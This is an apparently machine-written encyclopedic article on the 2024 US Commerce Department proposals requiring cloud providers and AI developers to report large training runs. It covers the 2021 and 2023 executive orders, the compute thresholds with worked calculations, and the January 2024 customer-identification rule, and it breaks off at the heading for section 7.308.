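# US reporting rules for cloud customers training large AI models

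## Background: rented computing power, large training runs and the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers

The US reporting rules for cloud customers training large AI models were two regulations that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and never finished. The cloud customer rule of January 29, 2024 would have made companies that rent out computing power identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a very large model. The quarterly reporting rule of September 11, 2024 would have made AI developers and owners of large computing clusters report on themselves. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys, wrote both. They carried out parts of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Under either rule, a company would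 have had to tell the government about a training run but would not have needed approval to start one.

The customer checks are older than the AI policy. They began in 2021 as a measure against hackers who rented American servers.

### Who controls what in the cloud

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's official definition, describes infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as a service in which a customer obtains processing, storage and networking and can run any software on them, including the operating system. The provider keeps control of the physical machines. A chatbot user, by contrast, uses finished software and controls almost nothing about the machines it runs on. IaaS customers can order capacity without speaking to anyone at the provider, and they typically pay for what they use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known sellers.

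This split also determines what a cloud provider can know. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies. It reports that providers already hold a customer's name, billing address, payment details and the IP addresses the customer logs in from. They know which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, and they monitor power use and network traffic to keep the machines working properly. By design, they ordinarily cannot look at the customer's code or data. So a provider can know that a customer ran ten thousand chips at full capacity for two months but have no direct view of the resulting model.

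A reseller opens an account with a cloud provider and sells the computing capacity to its own customers. The end customer still controls the software and the provider still controls the machines, but the account is in the reseller's name. If the reseller is a foreign company that never checked who its customers were, an investigator who obtains the provider's records may learn very little from them.

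Much frontier AI work runs on rented computers. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' data centers. A rule about foreign cloud customers would therefore miss all four, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and the other two do not rent from an outside provider. That is roughly why the government also wanted reports from developers and cluster owners themselves.

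### Operations, training compute and clusters

A training run is any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. An operation is one arithmetic step, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of operations in a run. A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by fast networking so that they can work on one run together. Its capacity is the number of operations it can perform per second.

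Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives the standard way to get from hardware to training compute:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network, and Epoch AI estimates that utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs.

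Take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster's theoretical capacity is $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. Let it run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization:

$$20{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

A single H100 working at the same pace would need 1.8 million days for this, or nearly 5,000 years. *The Life of a Token* (2026) points out that the largest models also do not fit in the memory of one high-end chip, which holds tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. Developers have to spread both the model and the work over many chips, which constantly exchange results, so the networking matters as much as the chips do.

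Developers also can't make up for having fewer chips by training indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months stops making economic sense, so developers who want more training compute than that allows have to add chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that joins more than 100,000 chips in several neighboring buildings into one cluster for training one language model. (HSDP is a way of dividing a model and its data among chips.) The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Amazon runs it for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the 800 or so megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

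A developer can also estimate training compute without counting chips. For an ordinary language model that goes through its training data once, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data comes to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the same total as for the cluster above. Epoch AI prefers this method where it has the figures, because it avoids guessing at utilization.

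The provider doesn't have those figures, but it knows how many chips the customer used and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues note that this gives only an upper limit on the size of any one run, since the customer may have spent the same hours training fifty small models or answering users' questions. The unit of computation is also somewhat imprecise. Epoch AI's counts treat operations on low-precision and high-precision numbers as equal, although the high-precision ones may contribute more to training.

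### How an agency makes a rule

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot give an agency power over private companies; that power has to come from a statute, a law passed by Congress. When a president orders a new regulation, the agency usually drafts a proposed rule, publishes it in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and gives the public some weeks or months to comment. The agency must consider the comments and may then revise the proposal or drop it. The rule becomes legally binding only when a final version takes effect.

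An agency that does not yet know what to propose can first issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which mostly contains questions. To repeal a final rule, the agency generally has to go through notice and comment again. An executive order is easier to undo, because a new president can cancel it without that process.

Two statutes provide the legal basis for the AI reports. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a factory's other work, pay for new industrial capacity, and require information from industry for national defense. It applies to American companies even when no foreign party is involved. A dispute arose in 2024 over whether it also authorizes the government to require regular reports on AI development.

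The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president investigate, restrict or forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that arises wholly or largely abroad. Most US sanctions are based on this law. It does not cover an American company training a model for itself on its own machines in the US, but it does cover the company's rental of those machines to a firm in Singapore.

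### Executive Order 13984

The customer checks rely on a national emergency that President Barack Obama declared on April 1, 2015, over hacking carried out or directed by persons outside the United States. This description comes from a later renewal of the emergency, reprinted by the trade-compliance service Visual Compliance (2024). President Donald Trump built on the emergency with *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which he issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

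Trump complained that foreign hackers rented American servers, used them for an intrusion, then destroyed the evidence and moved to other servers before investigators could obtain records through the legal process, and that foreign resellers made the hackers harder to trace. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), went further in a White House statement the same day, saying that abuse of rented US infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the intrusions at the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. O'Brien offered no evidence that this was true of every incident. Trump's narrower complaint has held up better, at least in that Commerce repeated it under Biden.

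The order, which does not mention AI, gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account. Providers would have to store the customer's name, address, national identification number, email address and telephone number, the means and source of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet), and the IP address and time of each login. Banks do something similar under "know your customer" rules against money laundering. The order set no minimum size, and both free trials and whole physical machines for one customer counted as IaaS. Commerce could grant exemptions, for instance to a provider that followed good security practices against abuse.

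The order also created "special measures" that went beyond record-keeping. The Secretary of Commerce could forbid accounts or attach conditions to them, either for a particular foreign person with a pattern of using US servers for attacks or reselling them for that use, or for customers in any country where a significant number of people did so. Other customers could still rent servers without permission. Before imposing a measure, the Secretary had to consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the harm to US providers and legitimate business. The Secretary could not use this power until 180 days after Commerce had issued final rules on identity checks.

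### The 2021 request for comments

The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021 without a proposed rule. On September 24 the U.S. Department of Commerce instead published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and allowed a month for replies. The department asked what records providers already kept, whether they knew who was using their services through resellers, how European privacy law would affect the new records, and how the government should check compliance. A central question was whether providers could verify foreign customers without, in practice, verifying everyone.

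ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) that cloud providers could not limit identity checks to foreign customers. A foreign customer could avoid the checks by claiming to be American, so Americans would have to prove that they were. ITIF added that providers would be checking identity papers by hand, remotely and in many languages, and that the stored scans would attract thieves. Its main objection was that the people the government most wanted to find would evade the checks by using stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market.

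The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) also expected abusers to use false identities. It said providers already detected abuse by monitoring account behavior, and that collecting names and passport numbers would not improve detection much. It worried more about Europe, where governments were backing policies likely to exclude American cloud companies and where US officials were trying to negotiate a new agreement on data transfers. Both organizations shared the order's aim but wanted the order rescinded in favor of cooperation between government and industry.

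In its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, the International Center for Law & Economics disagreed. It argued that providers will check customers less than society would want, because they profit from anonymous accounts and do not bear the full cost of the crimes that some of those accounts make possible. It did not see some burden on American customers as a reason to abandon the checks. It wanted a small set of initial checks, repeated from time to time, with each provider choosing its own method. It also urged the government to consider identity checks on business customers well beyond cloud services.

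Commerce received 21 replies and summarized them more than two years later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to that summary, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though most expected substantial costs. Many wanted the rules to cover as many services as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell only finished software. Some asked for exemptions for providers with good security, and others opposed any exemptions. Providers had no common practice for verifying customers, and normally required only an email address and a payment method to open an account. Commenters warned that special measures would lead foreign customers to move to foreign providers. The summary is favorable to the order and omits that ITIF and the Chamber had asked for the whole order to be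 withdrawn.

The objection that customers can cheat is a strong reason to doubt that identity checks will keep hackers out. It is weaker against the order's other purpose, helping investigators afterwards, because even a customer with a false identity leaves behind a payment and a list of login addresses. The objection that providers would have to check everyone depends on what the government is looking for. An attack may need only a server or two, which makes attackers hard to pick out among other customers. A very large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, which Heim and colleagues estimate costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Few customers buy on that scale, so a provider could examine each of them as banks examine their riskiest clients, including who ultimately owns the company, though Heim and colleagues accept that a rich and determined customer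 would be hard to identify.

In October 2023, before Commerce had proposed any rules under the 2021 order, Biden instructed the department to also require reports on foreign customers' AI training runs.

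## October 2023: Executive Order 14110 and its thresholds

In 2023, several people proposed monitoring AI training through the companies that rent out chips. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, made one such proposal to a Senate subcommittee in April. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he recommended using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies report large clusters, training runs and finished models. He also wanted the Defense Department's contracts with cloud providers to require "know your customer" checks on anyone about to train a large model. Microsoft also called for customer checks on AI computing.

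*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the most detailed version and explains the reasoning far more fully than the order does. It appeared in October, probably too late to have shaped much of the order.

### The case for checking cloud customers

Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would drive customers away from American providers and push China to build its own capacity. They also saw renting as easier to control than exporting, because a provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, while an exported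 chip can't be recalled.

They also had domestic reasons. The government would find out which companies were developing the most advanced models, learn something about the technology it might have to regulate, and be able to check whether AI companies were keeping the voluntary safety commitments they had made that summer.

Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could keep a running total for each customer and warn them at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. The checks would cover the company's registration, its directors, the people who ultimately owned it and, in general terms, what the computing was for.

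Providers would keep these records themselves and tell the government only about customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk might include unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to require a license before a provider could rent above-threshold computing power to anyone on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations under export restrictions.

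Egan and Heim took the model from banking and drew warnings from its history. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks mostly failed to comply until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Bank customers also learned to split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise split its computing among several providers, none of which would see the total. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, though they recognized that competition law might hinder this.

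They thought evasion would be manageable because large computing orders are hard to hide. A customer needs thousands of connected chips, has to ask for them in advance and usually negotiates with a sales team. They also expected customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. A rough count of operations is good enough unless many customers come close to the threshold, in which case counting errors decide who gets reported.

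Egan and Heim suggested building the scheme on the 2021 order, with light checks for all cloud customers and full checks for those developing frontier AI. They thought the president would probably need new authority to cover companies that train models on their own machines. Executive Order 14110 covered those companies too, but under a different law.

### Section 4.2

Biden signed the order on October 30, and its reporting provisions are in section 4.2. Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act and gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters.

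A company had to report if it was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. It had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to say who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone with a copy run the model) and how it guarded them. Finally, it had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

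The US standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers were to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to influence real or virtual events or to copy itself. On a plain reading, a developer that had run no such tests would have no results to report in the meantime.

The cluster reports were simpler. Any company, other organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. If Amazon ran a data center for Anthropic, Amazon would report the cluster and Anthropic would report the models it trained there.

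The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data (generally without human labeling) and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if the released product has safeguards against these uses.

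A developer can't easily apply a capability-based definition before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to define technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until Commerce defined them, the order's own thresholds applied.

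Sections 4.2(c) to (e) dealt with foreign customers. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking, so the order had to tie AI training to hacking. A US cloud provider would have to report when a foreign person rented its machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity." The report had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and Commerce could ask for more. The minimum did not include test results or the security of the weights, which a provider would ordinarily know nothing about.

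A provider would also have to bar foreign resellers from selling its service unless they reported when their own foreign customers carried out the same kind of training run. Suppose a firm in Singapore rented servers from an American provider and sublet them to a company in Malaysia that trained a very large model. The Singaporean firm would report this to the provider, which would pass the report to Commerce.

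Section 4.2(d) was broader and had no AI threshold. It gave Commerce 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to propose rules under which providers would require foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. Resellers would keep much the same payment, contact and login records that Trump's 2021 order required of US providers. Commerce could exempt resellers, accounts or customers, for instance where a reseller had good security practices to prevent abuse. Section 4.2(e) let Commerce use the president's IEEPA powers to carry out these requirements.

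Biden told Commerce to require reports under the DPA within 90 days, but only to propose regulations under IEEPA in that time. Cloud providers would therefore have no duty to report foreign customers until Commerce had considered public comments and issued a final rule.

The interim thresholds were as follows.

| | Developer's own model | Computing cluster | Foreign customer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
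| Who reports | The developer | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | The US cloud provider, with reports from foreign resellers |
| Law | DPA | DPA | IEEPA |
| Interim threshold | More than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data | Machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum capacity of $10^{20}$ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI | More than $10^{26}$ operations **and** training on a cluster of the kind described in the previous column |

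Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation. The order named both, so developers could not avoid the count by switching number formats. Under the order, the machines must also be "transitively connected," meaning each can reach every other, directly or through machines in between.

The last column has no lower threshold for biological models. A company would have had to report training its own protein model above $10^{23}$ operations, but a cloud provider would not have had to report a foreign customer training the same model below $10^{26}$, presumably because the legal authority for those reports concerned hacking.

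### Where the numbers came from

The order's main threshold, $10^{26}$ operations, had appeared in Matheny's testimony to a House committee in June 2023. That testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), suggested reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. In testimony in April, Matheny had given the figure for training runs as $10^{27}$ "bit operations," without defining the term. If it means operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, the April figure equals about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 16-bit numbers or $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ on 8-bit ones, which is close to the June figure.

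In September another RAND researcher, Alstott, who had worked on technology policy at the White House, told a Senate subcommittee that security requirements could begin above $10^{26}$ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Alstott also put the threshold for reporting clusters at more than 10,000 advanced chips.

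RAND also helped write the order, though how much is disputed. In a letter to RAND, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A spokesperson said RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly partisan and goes too far in saying the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models, like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and said developers might have to hold back models that were not safe enough. Section 4.2 requires neither, so a developer would report its own test results and could proceed whatever they showed. The reporting rules, though, closely resemble RAND's proposals, down to the choice of law and the number of operations.

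Henshall (2023) reported in TIME, in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that no model had yet reached the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Understanding AI, in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, reported a rumored figure of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold, and judged that the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gap closes in roughly a year.

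The order does not explain why it sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Alstott had compared that number with the size of existing models, and neither the order nor the RAND testimony offers evidence that models become dangerous at that point. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report. Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary, which seems fair as far as danger is concerned.

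A compute threshold is still defensible as a filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, that outsiders can check it afterwards, and that reaching a high threshold costs too much for universities and small companies. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $69 million, or $104 million after an allowance for bugs and failed attempts. He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. The European Union later chose a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, which costs $7 million to $10 million on the same assumptions. Clark expected it to catch far more companies than EU officials had anticipated. The American threshold was narrower than both the EU's and the GPT-4-level threshold that Egan and Heim suggested,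 which would have been closer to the EU's.

### The biological threshold

The threshold for biological models was $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, and so was much easier to reach. Clark estimated that $10^{26}$ operations on Nvidia's older A100 chips would cost about $119 million, again without allowing for failures. On those assumptions, $10^{23}$ operations would cost about $119,000, which a well-funded university lab could afford.

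Some models had already passed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, which was trained with about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Over a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The training compute of biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many more would soon have passed it.

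xTrimoPGLM-100B is a good test of how well chip-hours reveal training compute. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{23}.$$

According to Epoch AI, the developers trained the model on 768 A100s between January 18 and June 30, 2023. At 40 percent utilization for the whole period, those chips would have performed about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A provider working from chip-hours alone would have overestimated the run's compute by more than a factor of two.

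The biological threshold is lower because small specialized models can also be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to find toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. But MegaSyn designs molecules and does not work primarily with biological sequences, and the order had no lower threshold for chemistry.

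The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI calculates that a general model trained with $10^{25}$ operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, and they would still be a minority of its data. Only the general threshold would then apply, and the model would be a factor of ten below it. The language model Galactica-120B was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and some biological data, but Epoch AI thought it probably escaped the lower threshold because biological data was a minority of its training data too.

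### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The cluster threshold is in operations per second, so the number of chips depends on how fast each one works. At about $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers,

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{15}} = 100{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

This uses the theoretical maximum, as the order did. In a real training run at 40 percent utilization, the same cluster would reach the model threshold in

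$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

RAND's figures for clusters had been much lower. Alstott's 10,000 chips, at the same speed and utilization, would need about 289 days to reach Alstott's training threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. That is slightly more than the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run, so 10,000 chips is about the smallest cluster anyone would use to train above the threshold. Alstott did not say whether this was the reason for choosing the two numbers. The order kept the training figure but set a cluster threshold about ten times higher.

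The order also did not specify how precise the numbers in each operation had to be. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the choice of precision changes how many chips make a cluster reportable.

| Chip and number format | Maximum operations per second | Chips for $10^{20}$ per second | Chip-hours for $10^{26}$ at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
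| A100, 16-bit | $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ | about 321,000 | 223 million |
| H100, 16-bit | $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ | about 101,000 | 70 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ | about 51,000 | 35 million |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | $3.96 \times 10^{15}$ | about 25,000 | – |

The last row uses the speed on Nvidia's data sheet. That speed counts work the chip skips through "sparsity," a feature that lets it avoid some multiplications by zero. Clark notes that sparsity generally doesn't help with training and that the data sheet doesn't make this clear. The order specified capacity "for training AI," which is a good reason to ignore sparsity. That wording is less help in choosing between the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, because developers train models with both. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been reportable at the 8-bit speed but not at the 16-bit speed.

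The number format matters less for the model threshold, because training a given model on given data takes about the same number of operations in either format, though the 8-bit run finishes sooner. A developer can calculate that number from the size of its model and data. A cloud provider that knew only that a customer had used 35 million H100-hours would have to guess both the format and the utilization. The total would be about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations with 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization, but about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. Egan and Heim were right that providers already have the chip-hour figures, but converting them into operations is harder than they suggested.

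The order also did not say which operations count as part of a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* observes that estimates usually count only the final run on the main body of data, leaving out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole development project uses two to four times as much computing as training alone. A customer whose rented computing totaled $10^{26}$ operations might therefore have used only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ of them for the final run.

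### The double test for foreign customers

American developers had to report a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, regardless of the cluster they used. A foreign customer's model met the interim test only if it was trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and on a cluster with a capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second.

Take a foreign customer with a separate cluster of 30,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second. Its theoretical capacity is $3 \times 10^{19}$, less than a third of the cluster threshold. At 40 percent utilization it performs $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, so that

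$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.2 \times 10^{19}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 96 \text{ days}.$$

After about 96 days the model passes $10^{26}$ operations. Under the interim test the provider has nothing to report, but an American company training the same model on the same machines would have to report it. Any cluster of roughly 10,600 to 100,000 chips of this speed could complete such a run within nine months and stay below the cluster threshold.

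Training on 30,000 chips would take more than three times as long as on 100,000, but the customer would not pay more for the computing, because both runs use about 69 million chip-hours. A smaller cluster is also easier to find. The cluster threshold covered only machines in a single data center, so the customer could instead split a run between two, although slower connections between the sites would make training harder.

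The run might still have to be reported if the 30,000 chips belong to a larger connected cluster. Suppose a provider has 120,000 such chips on one network and rents a quarter of them to the foreign customer. The order referred to a model "trained on a computing cluster" of the required capacity and did not specify whether the provider's whole cluster counted or only the part the customer used. If the whole cluster counts, the provider must report the run.

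The order gave no reason for requiring both conditions. The drafters may have wanted a sign that providers could see for themselves, since a provider knows the size of its clusters much better than what customers do with them. That would not explain why the size threshold was so high, because a provider that can see 100,000 chips can also see 30,000. Section 4.2(c)(iii) let the Secretary of Commerce replace the test with other technical conditions.

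## January 2024: the proposed rule for cloud providers with foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the cloud customer rule with the Federal Register on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline and two and a half years after Trump's. The rule appeared in print on January 29, and the public had until April 29 to comment. Most of the text deals with identity checks, which Trump had ordered in 2021 to make hackers easier to trace. The reports on AI training that Biden ordered take up one of the eleven sections, 7.308.

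The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compares the identity checks with "know your customer" rules in other industries, which help companies spot fraud, theft and terrorism. A BIS office that investigates foreign threats to American information technology would have enforced the rule. That office was created in 2021 and got its first executive director in the month the proposal came out, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

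### Which companies counted as US providers

The proposed rule applied to any "U.S. person" that sold infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The term covered citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The American subsidiary of a foreign cloud company would therefore have had the same duties as Amazon. An American reseller that owned no servers would have had them too, although it could have adopted the identification program of the provider it bought from.

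The proposed rule would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Unlike a branch, which is part of the American company, a subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law, and commenters in 2021 had argued that the order did not extend to subsidiaries. For example, a customer who trained a model in a Dublin data center owned by an American provider's Irish subsidiary would have been outside the rule. If the subsidiary instead resold its American parent's capacity, it would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have had to supervise it.

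BIS kept the 2021 order's wide definition of IaaS, which it thought covered content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services (which pass traffic through another address) and domain name resolution (which turns web addresses into numerical ones). BIS excluded companies that only register domain names. It used the same definition for tracking AI training and for countering hackers, who might well use a content delivery network even though nobody trains a large model on one. As a result, many companies with no AI business would have had to run identity checks.

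### What a provider had to find out

Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program suited to its size, products and risks. It would have had to collect at least the name, contact, payment and login details listed in Trump's 2021 order, but not the national identification number the order also listed. BIS dropped that number because commenters persuaded the agency that checking it was burdensome and unnecessary. Customers that were companies would also have had to give the country whose law they were organized under, the names of their beneficial owners and the places from which they would use the service.

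BIS was inconsistent about whose details a provider had to collect. It wrote in the preamble, the explanation that precedes a regulation, that providers would collect the minimum details from all customers, but the regulation itself lists those details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For other customers, a provider needed enough information to establish that the customer was a US person, and it had to use "reasonable due diligence" rather than accept the customer's word. The difference might have been small in practice, since a provider has to ask every customer something to find out who is foreign.

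A provider had to verify the identities of only its foreign customers and foreign owners. It could check documents, use other methods such as comparing the details with outside records, or do both, as long as it could form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. For cases where it could not, its program had to state when it would refuse to open an account, when it would allow restricted use while it kept checking, and when it would close the account.

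A beneficial owner was an individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. A start-up with five equal owners, each holding 20 percent, would have had no beneficial owner under the ownership test, so the provider would have had to look for someone with substantial control. Arnold & Porter's client summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, notes that BIS did not define that term. BIS invited comments on its meaning.

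Because of the ownership test, the proposed rule would have covered some American customers. If a Delaware company had a French co-founder who lived in Paris and held 30 percent of the shares, the provider would have had to verify the co-founder's identity. If the co-founder lived in San Francisco, the provider would only have had to establish that, because the rule defined anyone located in the United States as a US person.

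The proposed rule would require providers to keep the records for two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it, so that investigators can still obtain them after an attack. Providers would also have to limit access to employees who need the records, for example through encryption.

Each provider would have to certify to Commerce every year that its program met the rule and that it had updated the program for new products and threats. The certification would also require business information, including the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts the provider could not verify, with the date it would shut down each one. The provider would have to describe its tools for detecting malicious activity and its tools for detecting training runs that could produce a covered AI model. New providers would have to certify before selling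 to their first foreign customer. Commerce could require a provider to submit a copy of its program within ten days, tell the provider to fix it, and request an audit.

The proposed rule applied to foreign resellers only through their American suppliers. The supplier had to make sure each reseller ran its own program that met most of the same requirements, and had to certify it every year. A supplier that knew a reseller had failed to correct a problem had to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS expected to give companies up to a year after the final rule to comply.

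### The exemption and the special measures

A provider could avoid most of the identity requirements by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program." It would have to list warning signs of malicious activity, keep the list current, watch its accounts for those signs and respond when it found them. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application for an exemption after consulting the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Having assisted police investigations and joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data would count in an applicant's favor. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time.

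The exemption did not cover section 7.308. An exempt provider that learned a foreign customer was training a covered model would still have had to report the customer's payment records and the names of the customer's owners, obtaining them first if it had never collected them.

BIS also added a procedure for the special measures in Trump's order, which restrict or forbid accounts for a foreign person or a whole country linked to repeated attacks. The Secretary would publish an unclassified explanation and notify two congressional committees within ten days, and the measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. For a country, the Secretary would have to consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how successful American investigators had been in getting information from it.

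The preamble and the regulation also differ on timing. According to the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulation, providers had 180 days before they had to comply, and Arnold & Porter gives its clients this longer figure. The grounds for a measure were hacking and the sale of services to hackers, and training a large AI model was not by itself a reason to impose one.

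### Section 7.308: which training runs to report

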